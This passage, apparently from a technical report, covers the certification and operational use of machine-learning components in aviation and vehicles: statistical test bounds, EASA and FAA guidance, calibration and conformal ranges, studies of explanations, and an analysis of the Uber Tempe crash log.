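The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true error is at most about 1.0% + 1.2% = 2.2%. To halve the 1.2% margin, they would need four times as many cases. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any measure of error between 0 and 1. If each case is simply right or wrong, an exact calculation lowers the limit on the true error from 2.2% to about 1.2%.

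When the network doesn't fail in any of n trials, a simpler formula works better. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and 10,000 support a bound of about 0.03%.

For failures that could destroy a large aircraft, the usual target is about one in a billion per flight hour. By the same formula, showing that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 100 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Nobody tests conventional software for that long either, and DO-178C relies on evidence of how people built and checked the program. Losing the trace and the coverage measure is therefore serious, because at the highest levels testing alone cannot make up for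 them.

#### Assumptions behind the numbers

These limits hold only if the labels are right, the model stays frozen, the test cases are independent of one another and of the training data, and they come from the same mix of conditions as the flights.

Engineers can accidentally break the test's independence from training. If they test 20 networks on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, they have partly selected for luck. To be 95% confident whichever network they choose, they have to replace ln 20 with ln(20 × 20), which raises the limit from 2.2% to 2.7%.

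The same correction shows why the training error is poor evidence. Training in effect picks the best network from all possible settings of the weights. A small network with 13,000 weights of 8 bits each has 2¹⁰⁴⁰⁰⁰ settings, and with 10,000 training examples the margin is 190 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 14 million examples. Sharper ways to calculate a limit on generalisation error exist, but the difficulty explains why EASA's objective LM-04, which calls for quantified limits, usually leads to a mixture of theory and extensive testing. An independent test set avoids the problem because the number of weights does not enter the calculation.

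The test cases may also depend on one another. If 10,000 images come from 100 landings, with 100 nearly identical frames from each, the engineers have only 100 independent cases. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the average error per landing, but with n = 100 the margin is 12 percentage points, so an observed error of 1.0% supports an upper limit of about 13%.

#### Conditions that an average hides

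A network's errors can also be concentrated in one rare condition. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of small networks that use camera images from a flight simulator to estimate an aircraft's position and heading relative to a runway's centre line. The table gives the squared error for both estimates together, so lower is better.

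| Training images | Tested in the afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Suppose a certifier accepts an average error of up to 5, and one test image in 100 shows the runway at night. The network trained only on afternoon images would pass with an average error of 4.1, although its error at night is about 20 times its error by day. Training on all four conditions helps a great deal, but that network still does far worse at night.

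The remedy is to set a separate requirement for each condition. To support an error rate below 1% at night, the engineers need about 300 independent night landings without an error. Four kinds of light, five of weather and ten of runway make 200 combinations, and testing them all this way would take 60,000 landings. All the images in this study show one simulated runway, so even an excellent result would be no evidence about other runways.

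### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA classifies AI by the role people play. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with one, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept only models that developers train offline from labelled examples, and none at design assurance level A or B. It also does not relax its requirements for a learned component that is a small part of a larger system.

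On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposal to turn its guidance into rules. The proposal sets out specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as its expected date.

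The guidance is also changing. EASA published a proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper* on 3 June 2026, with ten weeks for comments. The proposed issue adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples.

Until EASA adopts final rules, applicants must rely on the guidance and on special conditions for individual projects. Britain has taken a similar approach. In *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, its aviation authority judges that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover learned models.

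#### The draft standard

Industry hopes that ED-324/ARP6983 will do for learned models what DO-178C does for conventional software. EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. Engineers from both sides of the Atlantic contribute, so the FAA and EASA could both recognise the result, and a manufacturer would not have to prepare two sets of evidence.

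The first issue of the standard covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, at level C or below. Developers must still assess the hazards of the whole system, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment puts the learned component at level A or B. The committee could not agree on guidance for those levels. It also left out information security and human factors.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the state of the standard's seventh draft. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's committee web page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

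#### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA has a different objection, which is that the draft puts too much weight on how developers work and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. At meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and to supply evidence that the deployed system meets them. The illustrative examples below concern a network that recommends a cruising altitude.

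| Characteristic | What it covers | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Within 500 feet for 99% of the records |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD, and outside it | Never recommends more than the aircraft's maximum altitude |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | Average error below 200 feet on new flights |
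| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, in statistical terms | The error limit holds with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | How much the output moves when an input changes | 1% more weight changes the advice by at most 300 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Records for every band of weight, wind and temperature |

Engineers can check most of these by running the model, and none requires an explanation of why the model gave a particular output. The committee's slides describe the draft standard as performance-based too, so the difference may be one of emphasis. It still matters to an applicant, because a project with excellent records of its data and training could satisfy a process objective and then fail the FAA's check on sensitivity.

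### A network that recommends a cruising level

Collins Aerospace tested the American route with Recommended Cruise Level, a function that advises the pilot on the best cruise altitude. An existing algorithm can do this, but it takes a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function is at level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides.

Collins chose an easy case on purpose. Evans reports that Kyle Ford, an engineer at the company, told a panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the aim was to test the certification path. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

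The company began with a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and ODD. The paper also covered the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings. Test results showed that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements and the criteria for an advisory function.

The FAA handles such novel cases through an issue paper, in which it and the applicant settle how to approach certification. The two sides agreed on a means of compliance, which sets out how the new kinds of evidence can satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. The approved issue paper covers several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues take the case as proof that a network can be certified under existing processes. Cofer is a co-author,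 so Collins is partly judging its own project. The issue paper also establishes only which evidence counts and does not approve a finished product.

The case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because level D avoids the main difficulty. At that level, DO-178C does not require traceability to source code or structural coverage, even for conventional software. Cofer describes level D software as a "black box" that engineers test against its requirements. For a network, he suggested adding the ODD, the training and test data and a basic description of the architecture, which is close to what Collins submitted. The certifier therefore lost very little of the evidence she would have had for conventional software.

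Unlike the developers of a pedestrian detector, Collins also had an old algorithm that could supply a right answer for any combination of inputs, so more test cases required only computing time. If a million random cases produced no unacceptable error, the 3/n rule would support an error rate of about three in a million. That rate would apply only to the random mix of inputs, so Collins would still have to show that the mix resembled real flights or test the difficult regions separately.

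Simple networks like this one may be able to qualify at higher assurance levels. Cofer argued that a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even at level A. Its developers would have to complete the full learning assurance process and justify, through formal proof, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing, that it has no unintended behaviour. Networks that process images could not yet meet those objectives. The ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs each, are the kind he had in mind, and their justification would have to account for collisions like those Bak and Tran found.

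### An argument for a level A network

The FAA has also paid for research on the levels that the draft standard leaves out. The approach uses three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards do not suit. A product must have all three:

- Intent: what the developers specified is correct and complete, judged by what people want the product to do.
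- Correctness: the product does what the developers specified, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the hand-written braking rule, Intent would fail if 2.0 s were too short a limit for an icy road. Correctness would fail if a programmer typed 1.2 instead of 2.0. Innocuity would fail if leftover code from an earlier car could release the brakes. Developers argue for each property from premises and must support every premise with evidence. The approach doesn't prescribe which evidence to use, so it doesn't require a trace to the weights.

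Paul and colleagues at GE companies applied this to the runway network, as part of a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after landing. They assumed level A, since a wrong steering command could be catastrophic. Intent and Correctness were manageable because the developers write requirements for the data as well as the software, and keep the data for the final check separate from the development data. Innocuity was harder because nobody can identify which parts of a network the specification doesn't require.

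Paul and colleagues therefore stopped looking for parts and listed the ways the network could fail. Under their argument, developers must deal with every failure on the list, either inside the component or in the equipment that receives its output. An input filter blocks images unlike the training data, and the training data must include examples of all known variations that could affect the output. Neither measure helps if the network gets an ordinary image wrong, so the design has three cameras, each with its own network. If all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row, the flight management system announces a failure.

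The three cameras help most if the networks fail independently. Suppose each network fails on one landing in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one landing in a billion. If one failure in 100 has a cause that affects all three, such as darkness, they fail together on about one landing in 100,000. When that happens, networks with similar training might produce the same wrong answer, and the system would give no warning.

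Paul and colleagues acknowledge that developers can hardly prove that their list of failures is complete. They also leave open how to assign a network a failure probability, as is done for a conventional sensor. Without one, a safety engineer cannot show that the whole system meets a target failure probability of one in a billion. The report describes well what a level A argument would need, but it does not show that anyone can supply it. It also states that it is not FAA policy.

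### Explanation or validation

In its guidance, EASA expects any safety-related model to be explainable to the developers and certifiers who have to justify it and to the people who use it, even if its error rate is very low. If developers cannot get full insight into the model, EASA expects them to add other safety measures.

Ford takes the opposite view. Evans quotes him as saying that Collins verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". He said a pilot doesn't care whether a function is a neural network or conventional software, as long as it works and gives an alert when it fails.

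Some writers on medical AI make a related argument, that a model can be accepted on good evidence that it works, without an explanation of how. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for nearly a century before anyone understood how. He thinks a diagnostic model should face the same standard. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about one patient. They recommend thorough validation, including on data from outside the institution that built the model, and warn against requiring explainability before a model can be used.

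Rare conditions are the hardest test for all of these positions. Suppose that low sun on a wet runway makes the runway network steer the wrong way on one landing in 100,000.

Validation will probably miss a case this rare. A test set of 10,000 random landings has only about a 10% chance of containing one, and the engineers would need about 300,000 landings for a 95% chance. Drug trials have the same problem, since a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction cannot rule out a rate of one in 10,000. But doctors can report rare reactions after approval, and the authorities can then change the advice or withdraw the drug. Relying on later reports is reasonable for a headache pill but not for a level A function, because the first report may be of a crash.

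Ford's position works better here, because an engineer who judges a function by its effect on safety can assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and ask what happens next, even if she doesn't know about the low sun. If the cruise-level network gives odd advice, the pilot ignores it. Cofer describes a stronger safeguard from a flight demonstration of collision avoidance, in which conventional software could switch from a network's plan to one from a backup planner. But this works only if whatever checks the network detects the error in time and isn't affected by the same cause, so on the runway, another camera facing the same sun might not be enough.

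Explanations, unlike the others, could expose a bad reason before it causes an error. If the network follows the bright edge of the runway instead of the centre line, an explanation might reveal this on ordinary landings, and an engineer could guess that glare from a wet surface would mislead it. But current methods are poor at this. Adebayo and colleagues found that none of the three kinds they tested was effective when the user didn't already know what to look for. A certifier who sees sensible-looking maps for 500 landings therefore learns little about how the network would behave on a landing with a low sun.

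EASA is right to want explanations from developers, but mainly because explanations suggest what to test. A suspicious map would be a reason to collect or simulate 300 landings with low sun on a wet runway, and the results would be the evidence. A certifier could do without explanations of the cruise-level network's internal workings, because an existing algorithm can check any of its answers. For the runway network at level A, neither explanations nor validation would be enough today, so the certifier would have to insist on an independent source of position that does not depend on a camera.

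## Telling the operator how far to rely on a prediction

After a certifier accepts a learned model, its operators still have to decide how far to rely on each output. Operators of conventional automation mostly base that decision on its mode, its faults and what it will do next. An autopilot's display might show that the aircraft is climbing, that it will level off at 5,000 feet and that one sensor has failed. Crews can still confuse the modes, as the MD-88 captain did, but the program has a definite value for each item on the display.

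A learned predictor needs the same display, but its fault light stays off when the network misreads an ordinary picture, because no part has failed. The operator therefore also needs to know how likely the output is to be right and whether the current case resembles the model's training and test data.

### EASA's objectives for the person in the cockpit

Four objectives in EASA's *Concept Paper* cover these two needs. The illustrative examples concern a network that detects other aircraft for a pilot.

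| Objective | What the system must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in an output, from measurements or an estimate of its uncertainty | "Aircraft ahead, 92%" |
| EXP-05 | Check that the inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution | The roll angle is 65 degrees and the limit is 60. |
| EXP-06 | Check that the outputs are within the specified performance limits | The detected aircraft appears to be flying at 3,000 knots. |
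| EXP-07 | Check that the confidence is at the specified level | Confidence has fallen to 55% and the limit is 80%. |

The system must be able to do all this, but the pilot need not see all of it. EASA has a separate category, "operational explainability", for what reaches the end user. Under EXP-10, the company identifies which outputs need an explanation, based mainly on whether the person or the system makes the decision. A display that only helps pilots notice traffic needs no explanations beyond those that existing cockpit rules require. A system that recommends a diversion airport needs more, because the pilot has to judge its advice. A person who supervises several drones without watching them constantly needs enough information to override one.

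#### Content

Under EXP-12, an explanation should let the recipient judge whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests including the system's goal, its training context, the weight it gave each factor, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs it made and its data sources. For a diversion, the screen might show "Airport B: shortest flight, 2,500 m runway, weather report from 10:20". A pilot with a newer report of fog at airport B can then reject the advice without knowing anything about the network.

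Developers are already building tools of this kind. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition that EASA held in September 2026.

#### Detail and timing

Under EXP-13, the company chooses the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. The first three are sensible, but trust is a doubtful guide because a pilot who trusts the system too much would receive the least of the information that could correct her. EASA reasons that a trusting user may accept a shorter explanation, while a distrustful one may want more before she accepts a decision, but sometimes she should not accept it.

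Under EASA's EXP-15, the company should define when the explanation appears, and under EXP-16 the user can request more explanation. EASA counts training as "latent explainability", since a pilot who has learned how a system works can often explain its behaviour to herself. During a flight, an explanation should come before an action that affects how the crew flies the aircraft, such as lowering the landing gear. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards.

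EXP-17 requires the company to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA proposes no method for showing this. Under EXP-18 and EXP-19, the user must have procedures for responding when a monitor reports a problem and must learn of unsafe conditions in time to act. A message such as "Input outside training distribution" would meet neither requirement if nobody had told the pilot how to respond.

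### Confidence that matches the results

A confidence figure helps the operator only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose engineers collect 200 predictions that a model gave 90% confidence and find that 150, or 75%, were right. The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. With 200 predictions, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about 6 points, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The engineers repeat the comparison at 60%, 70% and other confidence levels, because a model can be overconfident at one level and well calibrated at another.

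Engineers can often improve a network's confidence figures without retraining it. The braking network's last step turned the value 1.59 into an output of 0.83. If the network is overconfident, the engineers can divide the value by a constant before that step. With a constant of 2, the formula 1/(1 + e^−0.795) gives 0.69. They choose the constant that makes the outputs best fit the results on scenes they did not use for training. Each output stays on the same side of 0.5, so the car brakes in the same scenes as before.

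Like an average error rate, good overall calibration can hide problems in particular conditions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 outputs with a stated confidence of 90%, and 900 of them are right, exactly as stated. If 744 of the 800 daytime outputs are right (93%) but only 156 of the 200 nighttime outputs are (78%), a driver who relies on the stated 90% at night is overestimating the model's accuracy.

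To be useful, a confidence figure must be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated. A model that is right 75% of the time and always displays "75%" is perfectly calibrated, but the operator cannot tell which quarter of its outputs to reject.

### A range from 99 past cases

For a prediction such as a train's delay, a range is often easier to use than a percentage. One way to calculate the range is conformal prediction, which uses the model's past errors and requires no knowledge of how the model works internally.

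Suppose engineers have 99 journeys that they did not use for training. For each journey, they calculate the error, which is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual delay. They sort the errors from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 6 minutes. When the model predicts a delay of 14 minutes for a new train, the display shows 8 to 20 minutes. A controller who can hold a connecting train for only 10 minutes then knows that passengers may or may not make the connection.

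The guarantee comes from counting. Put the new train's error, which nobody knows yet, together with the 99 old ones. If the new journey comes from the same mix of conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th. It is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors if it takes one of the first 90 places, so

P(actual delay is within the range) ≥ 90/100 = 90%.

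The probability is exactly 90% if no two errors are equal. In general, with n past cases and a target probability of 1 − α, the engineers use the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. They don't need to assume anything about the distribution of the errors or the accuracy of the model, though an inaccurate model will give wide ranges.

The 90% is an average over all the journeys the model might be used for. Suppose it snows on one journey in ten. The range could contain the actual delay on 95% of the journeys without snow and on only 45% of those with snow, because 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The controller sees the same 6 minutes either way, but the range would miss the actual delay on 55% of the journeys with snow. The engineers could calculate a separate range for snow if they had enough past journeys with snow. No method can give a useful guarantee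 for every possible combination of conditions, because most combinations have few past cases or none.

The average is also taken over the possible samples of 99 cases. If the sample happens to be unusually easy to predict, the range will be too narrow for later journeys in general. Nine samples out of ten would give a range that contains between about 85% and 94% of later delays. More cases would reduce this variation, but they would not help if the engineers collected them all in summer and the railway used the model in winter.

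The method can also produce a set of labels instead of a range of numbers. If an aircraft detector returns "helicopter or drone", the pilot learns that the detector cannot reliably distinguish the two, but she may be able to keep clear without knowing which it is.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Calibration and conformal ranges, like error rates, hold only if new cases resemble the ones the engineers tested. EXP-05 therefore calls for a check on every input.

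Checking the range is simple for conditions measured as numbers, such as height or roll angle. For camera pictures, engineers can compare the intermediate values that the network computes. They run the training pictures through the network and store a list of these values for each one. In service, the program measures the distance from the new picture's list to the nearest stored lists and raises a warning if it exceeds a threshold. The engineers might set the threshold so that 1% of familiar pictures trigger a warning.

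Suppose a car meets 100,000 scenes, of which 100 are truly unfamiliar, and the check catches 80% of those (the numbers are illustrative).

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar scenes | 80 | 20 |
| 99,900 familiar scenes | 999 | 98,901 |

Only about 7% of the warnings concern an unfamiliar scene, so a driver would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Raising the threshold would reduce the false warnings but increase the number of misses above 20. The driver would see a normal but unsupported confidence figure for each missed scene.

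Some misses come not from the threshold but from the values the check relies on, which the network learned to compute for its own task. If that task never required distinguishing a horse from the front of a lorry, a horse-drawn cart may produce values close to those of a lorry, and the check will classify the cart as familiar. Engineers can also measure the 80% only on unfamiliar pictures they thought to collect, which may leave out the worst cases.

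A network can be right about an unfamiliar input, such as a car in a colour absent from its training data, and wrong about a familiar one. The confidence figure and the input check therefore measure different things, and neither can replace the other. Output checks under EXP-06 catch some errors that both miss, because an aircraft speed of 3,000 knots is implausible even when the input is familiar and the confidence is high.

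### Experiments on whether explanations help

Many developers hope that a user who sees the model's reasons will notice when they are bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of this idea, run in 2022 and early 2023 with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They diagnosed two patients on their own and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw explanations.

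In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe explanations shown as heat maps over chest X-rays. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map could highlight irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

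| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps did not remove the harm. With the biased model, clinicians who saw them did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one large enough to cancel a loss of 11 points. To catch the error, a clinician had to do a lot of reasoning while thinking about the patient: understand what the map showed, notice the bones, connect them with age and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut.

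Saliency maps also added little in a smaller study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. It rose to 88.5% with the map, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

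#### A benefit with no better detection of errors

In the most informative recent experiment, explanations helped. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked each of 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable. Participants got advice from a language model, GPT-5.1, which had seen the photographs and specifications. The researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts.

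The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60. The group that saw only the overall advice made correct decisions 61.8% of the time. The figure was 63.1% for the group that also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, 63.9% for the group that saw the overall advice with a written explanation, and 66.9% for the group that saw everything. Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 points on average, just enough to pass the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance.

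The gain came from following the advice more often.

| What the display added | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate conclusions from photographs and specifications | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

The drop from 40.0% to 37.7% could be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped people catch errors. The separate conclusions made people significantly worse at catching them. They affected behaviour only when photographs and specifications agreed, when they led people to follow the advice more. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

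Since the advice was right three times in four, following it more often was bound to help. Explanations increased correct decisions by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = 3.0 points, and the separate conclusions increased them by 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 = 2.2 points. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right only half the time, the explanations would increase correct decisions by 1.2 points and the separate conclusions would reduce them by 0.6. A display that helps in ordinary conditions could therefore do harm in the unfamiliar ones where the model is least accurate.

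The experiment also shows why overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, should not be the only concern. Participants followed wrong advice in about 15% of their decisions but rejected correct advice in 21%. All four groups did worse than if they had always followed the advice, which would have made 75% of their decisions correct. EASA warns of both risks when it says that operators may "over-trust or under-trust" a system. These results may not apply to pilots using heat maps, because the participants were used-car buyers with no professional training who read a language model's written arguments.

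#### Accuracy, trust and catching errors

Studies that report a benefit from explanations often don't measure whether people detect errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found the improvement its title describes, but the researchers tested only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that contains no information.

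Users' trust is even weaker evidence that an explanation works. In one experiment covered by the review of medical imaging, 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation, and those shown counterfactual images scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not clinicians, and higher trust is desirable only if the model is reliable. An explanation that reveals a fault should lower trust. EASA's *Concept Paper* makes the same point about malfunction warnings.

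*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging support by people's performance and recovery from errors, as well as their confidence and trust. It also found that the best kind of support depends on the task, which may be one reason results vary so much. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations to the predictions didn't improve it further. They also cite work in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong outputs specifically. The results may differ because readers can check for inconsistencies themselves. Other research they summarise found that whether a person can independently verify a claim predicts her reliance better than whether she has an explanation.

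All these experiments probably overstate how well users would catch bad predictions in practice. Half of the predictions in the medical trial came from a biased model, and a quarter of the car advice was wrong. A pilot whose system errs once in 10,000 outputs has much less reason to stay watchful.

### Reasons, a warning or no output

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides most remedies for overreliance into those that get users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users understand the system and its reliability, through explanations or statements of certainty. Which kind will work depends largely on whether users have the time and means to check an output.

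| Situation | What to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has minutes and can check the reasons. | Reasons, their sources and a confidence figure or range | Choosing a diversion airport |
| She has seconds, or cannot check the reasons. | The output, with a plain warning if it is doubtful | Detecting other aircraft |
| A wrong output is worse than none, and she has another way to do the task. | No output when a check fails, and a message that it is unavailable | Showing the position relative to a runway |
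| She has no time to act. | Nothing until afterwards | Emergency braking |

Reasons are worth showing if they direct the operator to evidence outside the model. The graph in the cerebral palsy project did this by showing clinicians which seconds of the video to watch again. A heat map over a chest X-ray does it poorly, since the clinician has already looked at the X-ray and the map does not show why an area matters. Where time allows, the system can also prompt the operator for her own judgment before it shows the prediction. Mishra and colleagues report that such measures reduce overreliance but take more effort, so they suit a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones.

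Mishra and colleagues also suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability. Their participants saw conflicts but did not act on them, perhaps because nobody had told them how to. A better message might be "Photographs and specifications disagree. In such cases the advice is right 60% of the time." The 60% is illustrative, and the real figure would have to be measured before writing such a message.

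To decide when to withhold an output, engineers can compare costs. Let p be the probability that the output is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong one and N the cost of doing without. Showing the output is better if

(1 − p) · W < N.

Suppose we assign a penalty of 100 points to showing a wrong runway position from the camera and 5 points to showing none, because the pilot can use another instrument. The system should then withhold any position with a probability below 95%. This threshold depends on the model's probabilities being calibrated. If the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points, a position marked 96% is right only 81% of the time. Showing it has an expected penalty of 19 points, nearly four times the penalty for withholding it.

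The system must also show the operator when it is withholding a prediction. A traffic display that goes blank when the camera is dazzled looks the same as one with no traffic nearby, so the pilot needs to see "Traffic detection unavailable". If the system drives the car instead of advising the driver, withholding its output may mean not braking, so the braking network would need a fallback, such as the hand-written rule with its radar readings. If outputs disappear only in the worst weather, the operator has to take over when her workload is highest. EASA advises authorities to ask whether the human role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations".

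Engineers should test the finished display with wrong outputs as well as right ones. If operators reject 40% of wrong outputs with the old display and 60% with the new one, engineers need roughly 100 wrong outputs for each display to detect the difference reliably. A network that errs once in 10,000 outputs would take about a million outputs to produce that many errors for each display, so engineers have to plant the errors in a simulator. If they plant too many, operators will become more suspicious than they would be in service. One solution is to recruit about 100 operators for each display and show each operator a single error, late in a long session in which every other output is right.

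## Explaining a failure after it has happened

Accident investigators may have a year to explain a failure, compared with the seconds an operator may have to judge an output, but they depend on what the system recorded. They reconstruct the sequence of events, find the element that failed, separate the cause from its symptoms, and show that a correction would have prevented the accident.

Suppose a car with the hand-written braking rule hits a stopped lorry. The log shows a radar reading of 60 m when the real gap was 30 m. The investigator runs the archived code on the logged readings and gets a time to contact of 3.0 s, so the rule worked as written. When she replaces 60 m with 30 m, the code issues a brake command, which shows that the false reading caused the failure to brake. If she then finds that water in the radar's connector caused the false reading, the repair is a better seal.

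When a braking network fails to brake, an engineer can replay the camera image through it and reproduce the logged output, say 0.12, which is too low to trigger braking. To find out why the output was too low, she has to experiment on the network and search its training data. Both require records that a conventional project would not keep.

### What to record

Two EASA objectives cover recording while the system is in service. Under EXP-08, EASA asks the company to record the results of the checks on inputs, outputs and confidence. Under EXP-09, the company must provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does.

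EASA distinguishes three uses for the data. The airline monitors whether its crews use the system safely, the developer checks whether operating conditions have drifted from those it assumed, and accident investigators reconstruct what happened. Investigators need the full sequence of inputs and outputs, any breakdown in communication between system and user, and any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep its contents without power. The company must also supply tools to make the data readable.

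These objectives concern data from operation. Someone investigating a learned model's failure also needs material from the model's development, which the learning assurance records should contain.

| Record | What the investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, as converted for the onboard computer | Run the network that was in use, not its successor |
| The inputs, as the network received them | Reproduce the output, then change one thing at a time |
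| Outputs, confidence and warnings | Check the replay and see whether any monitor noticed a problem |
| Training data and labels | Look for missing conditions and wrong labels |
| What the user saw and did | Distinguish a model error from a misunderstanding |

Before analyzing the failure, the investigator has to check that the replay matches the log. If the log contains 0.12 and the replay gives 0.64, the investigator may have the wrong version of the model, or the recorder may have compressed the images. A saliency map made from that replay would explain the replay's output instead of the output the model gave when the failure happened.

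After two fatal crashes involving Ford's partly automated BlueCruise system, the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called for requirements to record crash data.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave the NTSB a detailed log, which recorded no sensor or system failure.

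The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. The software assigned no goal to "other" objects. If an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

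| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crossed the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
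| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it had only one position for her, which is not enough to calculate a speed. It therefore usually treated her as standing still. When it kept the same class long enough to calculate her speed, it treated her as travelling along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

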